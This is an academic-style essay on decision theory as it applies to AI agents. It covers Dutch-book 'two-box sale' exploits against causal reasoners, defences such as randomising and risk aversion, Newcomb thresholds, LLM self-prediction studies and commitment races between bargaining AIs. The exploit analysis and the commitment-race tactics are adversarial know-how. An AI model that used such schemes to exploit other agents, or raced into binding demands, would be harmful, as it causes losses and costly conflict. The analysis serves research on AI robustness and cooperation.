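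On Monday the causal buyer foresees that it will buy a box the next day. Because it is not making that purchase now, it treats it like any other future event, as evidence about what the boxes hold. It expects 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 if the sale goes ahead, so it pays the $0.20 to avoid the sale. It could have refused the fee on Monday and the boxes on Tuesday and lost nothing. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

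The buyer pays on Monday because of the rule it will follow on Tuesday. An evidential agent that expected to be using CDT by Tuesday would also pay.

One repair is to let the buyer choose a whole plan on Monday and stick to it. Such a buyer would never pay the fee, because refusing it and then buying nothing is $0.20 better whatever the boxes hold. But a plan made on Monday is too late to influence Sunday's prediction, so the buyer would still buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. It would have to settle its policy before Sunday to avoid both losses. Oesterheld and Conitzer also doubt that anyone can say when an agent should choose its plan. If it should do so at the first choice in the scenario, giving it a trivial choice before the predictor examines it, such as whether to eat a peppermint, would turn a two-boxer into a one-boxer.

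### What the seller needs and how fast the losses mount

A seller who is right much less than 75 per cent of the time can still profit. Suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + ε and the prize is X dollars. The causal buyer is sure to buy if X is above 2. The seller pays out (1/2 − ε) × X per sale on average, so she profits if X is below 2/(1 − 2ε). She would be right half the time if she filled one box at random, and any accuracy above that leaves a gap between the two limits. At 55 per cent, the upper limit is about $2.22, and a prize of $2.10 would earn her about $0.055 a sale. A seller who had the source code of a deterministic program could predict it perfectly.

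The buyer must also trust her enough to be confident that at least one box holds money, because a buyer that suspected a swindle would keep its dollar.

At $0.25 a sale, the buyer would take four million sales to lose $1 million. But the price could be higher. If it is always a tenth of the buyer's wealth, the buyer's average wealth falls by 2.5 per cent a sale and halves in 28 sales. If it is always a hundredth, halving takes 277 sales. A buyer that cared only about its average winnings would accept a price equal to everything it owned, and would then have a 75 per cent chance of ruin in a single sale.

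To make that offer, the seller would need three times the buyer's wealth to put in a box. A poorer seller has to start small, but she can soon charge much more if she predicts perfectly. With $3,000, she could charge $1,000 for a box, recover her $3,000 from the box the buyer left, and raise the price by a third for each later sale. After 25 sales she would have nearly $4 million. The danger to a rich AI therefore depends on whether it would keep buying after a few dozen losses in a row.

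### Choosing at random

A buyer who chooses by flipping a coin the seller can't predict will pick the full box half the time, gaining 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average at the seller's expense. Computers can draw random numbers from physical noise, so this looks like an easy defence.

But CDT gives an agent little reason to toss a coin. To a causal buyer, a toss is worth the average of the two boxes, which is never more than the better of them. The buyer will consider tossing only when the boxes seem equally good, and it could then just as well break the tie alphabetically, which a seller can predict. The philosopher Arif Ahmed illustrated this weakness with a 2014 example, which *Dicing with death* discusses. Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting there. For a small fee, the traveller can let an unpredictable coin decide, which cuts the chance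 of dying from nearly 1 to one half. A causal traveller who is undecided already thinks each city equally likely to be safe, so they see no gain in the coin and seem bound to refuse the fee. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, defends indifference here because the coin is as likely to make a safe trip dangerous as to make a dangerous one safe.

The seller can also punish randomising. If she only predicts a coin toss and leaves both boxes empty, the buyer may guess that they are empty and decline. But if she can watch for the toss and empty the boxes when she sees it, tossing causes a loss, so a causal buyer picks a box without tossing and the original scheme works again. Oesterheld and Conitzer think detecting a toss is at least as realistic as predicting a choice. That may be right for a human buyer. A program that generated its random number where the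 seller couldn't see it would be safe from this version of the scheme, but only if something had led it to randomise.

### Changing one's mind before choosing

Many causal theorists would say that the buyer stopped deliberating too early. On the view Solomon favours, a rational agent works out which option looks best, becomes more confident that it will take that option, revises its beliefs about the prediction to match, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the two-box sale, leaning towards B1 makes it more likely that B1 is empty, so B2 looks better, and leaning towards B2 makes B1 look better. The agent ends up equally inclined to buy either box. It never prefers to decline, because at every step at least one box looks worth at least $0.50 more than its price.

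Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, holds that an agent may choose an option only if it still looks best once chosen. No option in the sale passes this test, because buying B1 makes B2 look better, and declining makes both boxes look full and so worth buying. Schwarz concludes that the agent should stay undecided and let something other than rational choice settle the matter. If the seller can't foresee the outcome, the agent makes a profit on average, has no reason to pay Monday's fee and outperforms an evidential agent. If she can foresee it, no stable state exists. In that case Schwarz finds declining intuitively better than buying, but could also accept that no option is either permissible or forbidden. If the agent is a program whose code the seller has read, that code includes whatever breaks the tie, so this defence also needs a source of randomness hidden from her.

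Risk aversion helps more. Solomon applies it to a similar problem, in which an agent can take a sure $40 or one of two boxes that together hold $100. A predictor places the money to frustrate the agent's choice. The boxes hold $50 on average, so an ordinary causal agent always prefers one of them to the $40. An agent following Solomon's risk-averse rule squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. It can then value each box at as little as $31.25, so it can take the $40.

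In the two-box sale, a buyer that followed the same rule would value a 50 per cent chance of $3 at $0.75 and could refuse to pay $1. To be sure of a sale, the seller would need to offer a prize above $4, and she would then make money only if she predicted correctly more than 75 per cent of the time. Risk aversion this strong would prevent the seller in the original example from profiting, but not a seller who had the buyer's source code.

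Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more thorough change. The buyer could use several sets of probabilities, including one where B1 is probably empty and one where B2 is, and judge each option by the set that gives that option the lowest expected value. It would then buy neither box, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Learning from losses

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that a causal agent would keep playing a game it cannot win, buying again even after losing money on every sale. The agent learns nothing new from its losses, since it knew from the start how accurate the seller's predictions were. Its error, if it is one, lies in how it uses that knowledge.

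A system that judges its methods by their results would behave differently. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a learner that faces a long series of choices. In one example, a simplified sale, a safe option always pays 1/2, and a tempting option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the tempting option therefore gets nothing.

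The learner considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. In the long run, the learner's own estimates must not exceed what it earns on average. To keep rejecting a hypothesis that predicts more than its own estimate, it must keep testing that hypothesis and find that the rewards fall short. The hypothesis "take the safe option and get 1/2" is always correct, so the learner can reject it only a limited number of times. After that it must expect at least 1/2, and it can earn that much only by taking the safe option nearly every time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that such learners come to earn at least whatever amount some option guarantees, and so avoid Dutch books in the limit.

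Because the result holds only in the limit, it doesn't bound how much an AI could lose while learning or protect it against a single enormous offer. It does suggest that a seller could not keep exploiting an AI that learned in this way, even if the AI began by reasoning causally.

### Whether a sure loss shows irrationality

Some causal theorists accept that the agent loses but deny that this counts against it. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that for almost any two theories, each outperforms the other in some problem. In his example, a player sees a coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon that has predicted the player's strategy then guesses how the coin fell. An evidential player says "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails, which reveals the result to the demon, and averages 42 units. A player who follows one version of CDT always says "Up", so the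 demon learns nothing about the coin, and averages 127.

That game doesn't fully answer Oesterheld and Conitzer, because nobody in it pays for something they could have had for free. A two-step game by Ian Wells, which Weatherson also discusses, comes closer. In it, an evidential agent pays to restrict its own later choice, much as the causal buyer pays on Monday.

Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that a rational agent's preferences may change over time. For example, a causal agent stops wanting to bind itself to one-boxing once the predictor has examined it and it can no longer influence what is in the box. But between Monday and Tuesday, the only change is that the purchase has become the agent's present choice. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed attributes a class of guaranteed losses to this special treatment of one's own present act.

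His best-known case is Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. A causal agent trusts the predictor and bets that it was right. Whatever the prediction and whichever boxes the agent took, making the opposite choice at both stages would have paid $50 more. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* replies that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like another person's. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma also do worse than they might have, though neither could have produced the better result alone. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds a coin to the first stage. He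 finds that on his preferred version of CDT, an agent able to fix both choices at once would average $75, while one that chose step by step would get $125.

Schwarz is less comfortable with a case from Dmitri Gallow. An agent takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. The predictor has arranged the contents so that a causal agent always pays to swap and, if the predictor never errs, always ends up $60 poorer. An evidential agent keeps its box and breaks even. Schwarz defends the causal agent by arguing that the predictor treats the two unequally. It puts a $100 debt in the box it expects a causal agent to take first, but leaves the evidential agent's box empty. This may show that the causal agent isn't irrational, but the agent would still lose $60.

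In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) separates these two issues by treating each case as an experiment. The experiment can vary either the agent's act while the prediction stays fixed, or the agent's theory while the predictor is free to respond. The second experiment is the relevant one for an AI's designers, and it shows that an AI designed to follow causal decision theory loses money in the two-box sale.

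Ahmed also has a case that needs no predictor. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes that the distant past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She must choose between two bets on the proposition that they determined her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 pays $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. If she takes Bet 1, the proposition is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, it is true and she wins $1. But a causal agent takes Bet 1, because its payoff is $9 better than Bet 2's whatever the past was like. *Decision-making under determinism* replies that the past and the laws together settle what she does, so nobody can hold both fixed while imagining her acting otherwise. Sandgren and Williamson have proposed a "selective" version of CDT for such cases. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing,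 and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon agrees that it avoids Ahmed's counterexamples but doubts that it still recommends two-boxing in every Newcomb problem.

Suzie's case is less useful to a swindler than the two-box sale because she has to take one of the bets. If she could decline, she would accept Bet 1 only if she thought there was more than a one in eleven chance that the past had determined her to take Bet 2. A causal agent that understood its own reasoning would put that chance near zero and decline.

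## The sceptical case that noise and opacity bring the theories' advice together

Nearly all the losses described so far require someone who can predict the agent's choice. The extorter needs to know that the victim will pay, and the seller of the two boxes needs to guess which one the buyer will pick. Sceptics doubt that such people will be common enough to matter. They argue that real forecasts are noisy, that agents are hard to read, and that an agent who understands its own motives learns little from its own choice. In those conditions EDT and FDT mostly recommend what CDT recommends, and an AI that followed the wrong theory would rarely lose anything.

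Some sceptics, including Ahmed, defend EDT. Ahmed calls a version of Newcomb's problem with a 90 per cent accurate predictor a "science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever face. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has asked for a full description of one such case, including why a rational person would believe the probabilities it needs, from those who think that Newcomb's problem forces a rethinking of evidential theories. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the statistician Radford Neal quotes both men and takes up Bermúdez's challenge. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, argues that cases where the rules disagree are rare, and that people can often handle them by changing some other part of the problem, without deciding which rule is correct.

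### How accurate a predictor has to be

Noise is the easiest part of this case to test. Call the small prize K and the large prize M. In Newcomb's problem, K is the $1,000 in the transparent box and M is the $1,000,000 that box B may hold. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose that it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. An evidential agent then values the options at

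One box: R × M

Both boxes: K + (1 − R) × M

It prefers one box when the first sum is larger, which works out as

R > 1/2 + K/(2M)

| Small prize (K) | Large prize (M) | Accuracy above which EDT one-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 50.05% |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 55% |
| $1,000 | $3,000 | 66.7% |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | 75% |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | no accuracy is enough |

A causal agent takes both boxes in every row, so the two theories agree only when the predictor's accuracy is below the figure in the last column. If the large prize is just twice the small one, both theories recommend taking both boxes when the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time. If it is a thousand times larger, they disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Noise alone therefore doesn't make the theories agree when one prize is much larger than the other.

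If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only 60 per cent of the time, an evidential agent values one box at $600,000 and both boxes at $401,000, so it would take one box. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem in print in 1969, presumed that everyone would take both boxes at that accuracy. Neal disagrees, and thinks that many people would take one box.

A predictor may be better at spotting one-boxers than two-boxers. Whether or not it is, an evidential agent takes one box when the chance that box B is full is more than K/M higher if the agent takes one box than if it takes both. The difference between the two chances is 0 for a predictor who guesses and 1 for one who never errs.

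### Opacity and forecasts that depend on the agent's algorithm

A functional agent ignores part of that gap. It asks how often the forecast would have been different if its own algorithm had given a different output. Suppose that a share d of the forecasts come from an accurate model of the algorithm. The predictor bases the others on something the algorithm doesn't affect, such as the agent's age, and they fill box B with probability b. The options are then worth

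One box: d × M + (1 − d) × b × M

Both boxes: K + (1 − d) × b × M

The terms containing b are the same for both choices, so the FDT agent takes one box when d is larger than K/M. With the usual prizes, more than one forecast in a thousand must depend on the agent's algorithm. If K is half of M, more than half must. If the forecasts that don't depend on the algorithm are coin tosses, the predictor's accuracy is 1/2 + d/2, and the FDT agent starts to take one box at the same accuracy as an EDT agent.

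The two theories give different advice when a predictor is accurate for some other reason. Neal describes one who sorts people into groups. Suppose that 80 per cent of people belong to a group whose members take one box 5 per cent of the time, and the rest belong to a group whose members take one box 55 per cent of the time. A predictor who knows only a person's group can be right about 77 per cent of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, if she makes some of her forecasts at random. An evidential agent that doesn't know its own group will take one box as long as K is less than 54 per cent of M. A functional agent takes both boxes whatever the prizes, because its group would have been the same whichever choice it made. But if a group's members choose alike because they reason alike, the forecast depends partly on the agent's algorithm, and functional theorists have no agreed way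 to say how much.

Neal's example meets most of Bermúdez's challenge, since it needs only statistics, money and some dishonesty. The dishonesty is needed because the predictor has to collect her data by telling people they face a real predictor before she has become one. It is much less clear that anyone has a reason to do this, and Neal expects that nobody ever will.

Opacity, the degree to which others cannot observe or infer how an agent decides, lowers d. (Greene notes that David Gauthier, Derek Parfit and John Broome call an agent "transparent" when others can predict it, which has nothing to do with whether the agent can see into the boxes.) Opacity protects a causal agent from predictors who would exploit it, but it also stops a logical agent from benefiting from its reputation for firmness. In the Ultimatum Game, a Responder's refusal to take less than $9 pays off only if the Proposer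 is about 89 per cent sure of it. That threshold is much higher than the one in Newcomb's problem, and ordinary doubt would usually keep the Proposer below it.

The theories may also give the same advice at the other extreme, where the predictor almost never errs. Neal argues that such accuracy is possible only if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts in detail. The participant then could not tell whether it was real or simulated. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose a causal agent thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and cares what the real participant receives. Taking one box gains it M/2 on average and costs it K/2, so it takes one box too.

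On this account, CDT and EDT disagree only about predictors that do better than chance without running a full simulation. An AI could easily meet such predictors. Somebody might predict a program's choice by proving a fact about its code, or by running a model that needs less compute and usually gives the same answer. Neither method would give the AI any reason to think it was inside a simulation.

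### What an agent learns from its own choice

So far the evidential agent has treated its act as evidence about the predictor, but it may already have that information before it acts. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines an agent that feels a tickle in its little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once the agent has noticed whether the tickle is there, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box. An evidential agent would then take both boxes, just as a causal agent would.

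Nobody has such a finger, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires always serves as a substitute. Whatever allows the predictor to foresee a rational choice must work through those beliefs and desires, so an agent that knows them already has the evidence its act would provide. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, because it defends EDT against the charge that following it would mean giving up harmless cigarettes.

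Brian Skyrms found a difficulty in this argument. Suppose an undecided evidential agent is thinking about Newcomb's problem. One-boxing looks better at first, so the agent leans towards it. As the agent grows surer of what it will do, it learns about itself, and the gap shrinks. When the gap reaches K/M, the two options look equally good and the agent has no reason to lean further, so it remains almost, but not fully, certain that it will take one box. Huttegger replies that a tie is no reason to stop deliberating. If the agent keeps examining its motives, the gap keeps shrinking, two-boxing comes to look better, and the agent ends up certain that it will take both boxes.

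All this assumes that the agent can find out what motivates it. David Lewis objected that decision theory should also cover agents who are only partly rational, who may be unable to tell before they act how strong their beliefs and desires are. Huttegger thinks this objection matters little for comparing the ideal versions of two theories, but he accepts that the defence can fail when the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does.

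The formula for the gap shows how much self-knowledge the defence needs. If the predictor is perfect and K is half of M, the agent's self-knowledge has to explain away half of the correlation between its act and the forecast. With the usual prizes, where K is a thousandth of M, it has to explain away 99.9 per cent.

### A copy that chooses partly at random

Suppose, for example, that an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Let m be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the agent. For an evidential agent, cooperating is worth m − (1 − m), or 2m − 1, and defecting is worth 2 × (1 − m), so cooperating is better only if m is above 0.75. Newcomb's problem has the same threshold when K is half of M, because defecting always adds 1 to the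 agent's payoff, half of the 2 that the copy's cooperation always adds.

Even exact copies of a language model can answer the same text differently, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose that both copies cooperate at the same fixed rate and that each draws its choice independently. The agent doesn't know the rate and thinks every value from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely (a uniform prior). Cooperating is evidence of a high rate and raises its best estimate to two thirds, while defecting lowers it to one third. Either way, the copy has only a two-thirds chance of matching it. Cooperating is then worth 1/3 and defecting 2/3, so the evidential agent defects against its own copy.

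Researchers who trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on dilemmas like this one give a general rule. Let p be the agent's average estimate of its cooperation rate before it chooses, and let V be the variance of that estimate, a measure of how unsure the agent is. The gap is then

V / (p × (1 − p))

and for these payoffs it has to be above one half. With p at one half, V must be above 1/8, and a uniform prior has a variance of 1/12. An agent that is sure it always does the same thing, but has no idea which, has a variance of 1/4 and cooperates. An agent that knows its rate exactly has a variance of 0 and defects.

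Larger stakes change the result again. In the earlier version of the dilemma, with $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation and $1,000 for mutual defection, the gap only has to exceed 0.001 for the agent to cooperate. An agent that starts with a uniform prior and then observes n of its own past choices in the same dilemma has a gap of 1/(n + 3), so it would keep cooperating until it had observed nearly a thousand choices.

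This self-knowledge doesn't affect a functional agent that regards both choices as coming from one algorithm, because it treats the rate of cooperation as something it sets for both players. In the small dilemma, two players who both cooperate at rate p each get an average payoff of p, so the best rate is 100 per cent. The tickle defence can bring EDT into line with CDT, but a sceptic who wants FDT to agree as well has to show that the other party's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm.

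Some current models behave as if they had a similarity threshold for cooperating. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models and found that all but the oldest defected almost every time in a standard one-round dilemma. Several switched to full cooperation once the experimenters told them the other player was similar enough, and changing the payoffs shifted behaviour in a predictable direction.

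### How common such problems are in ordinary life

Soares takes almost the opposite view to the sceptics in his essay *newcomblike problems are the norm*. People judge each other within moments of meeting, from faces, posture and tone of voice, and they act on those judgements, so a Newcomb-like problem doesn't require a perfect mind-reader. Soares says that a person faces such a problem whenever information about their decision reaches others through a channel they don't control, provided that they would have leaked different information if they had been going to act differently. That condition, like d in the formula above, excludes signals that would have been the same either way.

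His main example is a job interview. A candidate who looks confident on coming in gets the job, worth $100,000. A candidate who looks shy doesn't get it, and if they then act boldly, they are also laughed at, which counts as a $10 loss. People who know they will act timidly look shy when they come in. Once in the interview, a candidate who follows causal decision theory reasons that the first impression is already made and that acting timidly can only save $10. The candidate could foresee this reasoning, so they looked shy when they came in and don't get the job.

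DiGiovanni answers Soares case by case in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. In the interview, deciding beforehand to be bold makes the candidate confident, which is ordinary causation. A candidate who hasn't decided this and notices halfway through that they are being shy can't repair the first impression by suddenly acting boldly. Poker players who control their faces are also just causing useful signals. DiGiovanni suggests that seriously considering a nasty act produces the tiny expressions that give away an untrustworthy person. Once people take account of what they know about their own character and reasoning, going through with the act adds little evidence.

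In the comments, one reader objected that acting is never quite the same as really not intending to fold. DiGiovanni replied that being a certain sort of person is largely a habit, which people build over time and which affects how others treat them.

DiGiovanni adds in a footnote that the candidate's self-knowledge needn't be perfect, only good enough to remove the evidence that would affect the choice. With Soares's figures, nobody knows themselves well enough to meet that requirement. Boldness costs at most $10 and the job is worth $100,000, so an evidential candidate would act boldly if doing so raised the probability of having looked confident by a hundredth of a percentage point. Real interviews are less lopsided, because a candidate who blusters can lose a job that was within reach, so a rough knowledge of one's own temperament might be enough.

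Soares and DiGiovanni disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that a candidate who reasons causally and saw the interview coming would resolve to be bold. Soares describes keeping that resolution as a departure from causal reasoning, while DiGiovanni says the resolution has removed the timid option. They disagree mainly about people who were read before they had any chance to prepare. DiGiovanni's causal explanations fit most of Soares's examples well, since people who interview, play poker or deal with colleagues usually know in advance that others will be watching.

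Leaked information also goes out of date. A commenter on Soares's essay imagines a traveller who gets a lift by promising to pay on reaching town. In town, somebody gives the traveller a new argument for not paying. The traveller could act on it without having shown the driver any sign of this, because they hadn't heard the argument when the driver looked at their face.

### How well anyone can predict people

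Experiments on Newcomb's problem have mostly used pretend predictors. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, with 20 points in one box and perhaps 250 in the other. There was no program, but 65 per cent took only one box. The experimenters later found that a simple rule based on those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures overstate the rule's accuracy, because the experimenters picked it using the same 40 people. Even so, with those prizes, a predictor only has to be right more than 54 per cent of the time for evidential decision theory to recommend taking one box.

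Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four studies with 1,305 people. In the first two, participants played for a sure $1 and a possible $3, and some heard that an AI had predicted their choice. In the larger of the two, 45 per cent of those who had only read about the AI took one box, as did 42 per cent of those who had first chatted with one, compared with 15.3 per cent when a random device filled the box. Again, the AI had made no real prediction. The experimenters estimate that taking one box reduced earnings by 10.7 to 42.9 per cent, depending on the AI's supposed forecasts.

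These people's choices fit poorly with evidential reasoning, although Naito and Shirado lean towards that explanation. With prizes of $1 and $3, EDT recommends taking one box only if the predictor is right more than 66.7 per cent of the time, and participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy was about 62 per cent. At that accuracy, taking one box is worth $1.86 on average and taking both is worth $2.14. One-boxers and two-boxers also held similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy. Some one-boxers may have trusted the AI enough to justify their choice, but many seem to have responded to the mere idea of a forecast. In a further study of five rounds, the AI always forecast two-boxing, and 30.6 per cent still took one box in the last round after it had repeatedly been wrong about them.

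Some real predictors of individuals are "digital twins", language models that researchers give a person's past answers and ask to respond to new questions as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 71.7 per cent for one set of twins, about 87.7 per cent of the consistency that people show when they answer the same questions twice. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that people repeat their answers only about 82 per cent of the time, which leaves a predictor limited room to improve. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites nearly the same accuracy for twins of 2,058 Americans. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model gave exactly the right answer 57.3 per cent of the time from a full survey transcript and 62.3 per cent from a better summary of it.

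Survey questions often have more than two answers, so these figures don't convert directly into R. A low average error can also mislead. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that most models' estimates of personality stay close to the population average. A predictor that forecasts the same thing for everybody may often be right, but its forecast doesn't vary with the person's choice, so it gives neither an evidential nor a functional agent any reason to take one box.

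A predictor also cannot rely on what people say they will do. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), people talked with AI agents and then chose whether to cooperate with them. In the later games, 96 per cent of those who announced a decision promised to cooperate, and they broke 27.6 per cent of those promises.

### Whether AI systems are easier to predict

A company that holds an AI's weights, or a thief who has stolen them, can run a copy in a situation that the original hasn't yet met, which no psychologist can do with a person. If the copy receives the same input and the same random numbers, it will make the same choice, so d is close to 1. Most other parties can only send questions to a hosted model, without knowing its private instructions, what it remembers or what it has just read.

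They can still consult its record. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who knows the other player is GPT-5 Nano can predict defection and nearly always be right.

EDT and FDT give different advice when there is such a record. An evidential agent that knows its own record learns almost nothing by defecting once more, because the opponent would have forecast defection anyway, so it has no reason to cooperate. A functional agent takes into account that its algorithm produced the record, and that a more cooperative algorithm would have produced a better one. If most predictions of AI systems come from past behaviour, as seems likely for parties without access to the weights,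 EDT will often give the same advice as CDT to an agent that knows its record, while FDT recommends something else.

Current models don't have much of this self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did. When the models had information about the test items, their answers about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 for their answers about "capable AI agents in general" and 0.35 for other models' answers about themselves. An outsider could therefore predict a model better by questioning other models than by questioning the model itself, which is close to the situation where Huttegger accepts that the tickle defence can fail. In a choice between two equally common options, a forecast that correlated at 0.35 with the choice would be right about 67.5 per cent of the time. That accuracy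 is ample for Newcomb's usual prizes but too low when K is half of M.

Other results on self-knowledge are mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it. It also describes a rival explanation, that models are good at predicting anything similar to themselves and have no special access to their own workings. When two decision rules fitted a scenario equally well, models were only slightly better than chance at saying which one they would use. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a simple statistical tool given only the input matched the models' performance on several tests of introspection.

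But an AI has another way to learn about itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are very bad at estimating what they would have decided with different information, but can find out by sending the altered question to a copy of themselves. An AI that did this a thousand times before playing against its copy would have roughly the self-knowledge that the tickle defence requires, even at lopsided stakes. An evidential AI might prefer not to run the test, just as it would pay not to look inside box B. It would foresee that knowing how often it cooperates would lead it to defect, and that its copy would probably do the same.

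A predictor must also act on its forecasts, and models don't always do so. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gap between how well models predict other players and how well they play. Researchers have tried to close this gap by having the model predict the opponent's move before choosing its own.

Developers can affect much of this, as the talk on real-life Newcomb problems would suggest. They can keep an AI's weights secret and give it random numbers that outsiders can't see, which would spoil both the two-box sale and an extorter's test runs. But secrecy also prevents an AI from using its code to assure others that it will cooperate. DiGiovanni points out that even causal agents can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's code and make its cooperation conditional on what it finds there.

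## The view that bargaining can break down under any decision theory

If the sceptics are right, an AI would seldom lose much by following one decision theory instead of another. But two AIs could follow the same theory, make no mistake by its standards, and still end up in a fight that leaves both worse off than almost any deal would have.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Anthony DiGiovanni worry most that two parties could bind themselves to incompatible demands, whichever decision theory each of them holds. Kokotajlo described this danger in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*. DiGiovanni has developed the argument at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

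### Collective action and bargaining

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and lack only a way to achieve it. DiGiovanni calls this a collective-action problem in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. AIs that can read each other's code could solve it by making their cooperation conditional on each other's.

In a bargaining problem, there are several possible deals that can't be improved for one side without making them worse for the other, and each side prefers a different one. In the standard example, the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. A conditional promise doesn't help much here, because "I'll accept the fair outcome if you will" doesn't specify which outcome is fair.

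DiGiovanni distinguishes the collective-action problems that nature poses from the bargaining problems that other AIs pose. More capable AIs should be better at overcoming an obstacle they all want to remove. It is less clear that greater capability would help when the obstacle is an equally capable AI that wants a larger share.

An agent that follows causal decision theory and gives in to a committed extorter at least avoids a fight. A fight happens only if both parties have lost the ability to give in.

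### How a commitment race works

Kokotajlo's argument is about "consequentialists", a term he uses narrowly for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their options, even if somebody's bad behaviour put them there. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating and will usually give in to a credible threat themselves. Causal agents and many evidential agents fit this description.

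Suppose two such agents, A and B, have to divide something, and each can bind itself to a demand. The race then goes as follows.

1. A works out that if B learned that A was bound to a large demand, B would settle for what was left. A would therefore gain by binding itself.
2. B works out the same thing about A.
3. Each realises that if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, it will be the one that settles.
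4. Each therefore has a reason to bind itself soon, before it has thought much about the other.
5. If both do this without knowing about each other, they are like two drivers who throw their steering wheels out of the window at the same moment.

An agent wins the race if the other learns of its commitment while still free to respond, even if the winner did not commit first. If A binds itself on Monday, and B binds itself on Tuesday without having heard, A gains nothing by going first. But suppose B reads A's source code on Monday and sees that, whatever B does, A will bind itself to a large demand on Friday. B will then plan to take the smaller share, so A wins the race on Monday, before making its commitment.

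Studying a rival for too long can weaken an agent's bargaining position. An agent that simulates its rival in detail may discover that the rival will insist on a large share. Its best response is then to settle for less, and a rival that expected to be studied would have chosen its demand with this in mind. An agent that committed itself before running the simulation would avoid this pressure. Even rough reasoning about what a rival probably wants can have the same effect, so agents have an incentive to stop thinking early.

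An agent can also protect itself by refusing to learn what the other agent has committed to. In a game of Chicken, a blindfolded driver can't see the other driver throw out their steering wheel, so the blindfolded driver isn't influenced by it. But if both drivers wear blindfolds, each has to guess what the other will do, and they can still crash.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either finds out that the other has.

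DiGiovanni doubts that bargaining would be safe from breakdown if each AI could withdraw its demand when the other made an incompatible one. An AI might leave out this escape clause because it thinks a rival who saw the clause would demand more in order to trigger it.

### A race over 100 units

The incentive to gamble is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that A and B are dividing 100 units. Without knowing what the other has done, each commits either to a high demand of 60 or to a modest policy of asking for 50 but accepting what is left if the other has demanded more. The table lists A's share first.

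| | B demands 60 | B is modest |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| A is modest | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Let h be A's probability that B makes the high demand. If A's own choice tells it nothing about B's, its options are worth

High demand: (1 − h) × 60 = 60 − 60h

Modest policy: h × 40 + (1 − h) × 50 = 50 − 10h

The high demand is worth more when h is below 0.2.

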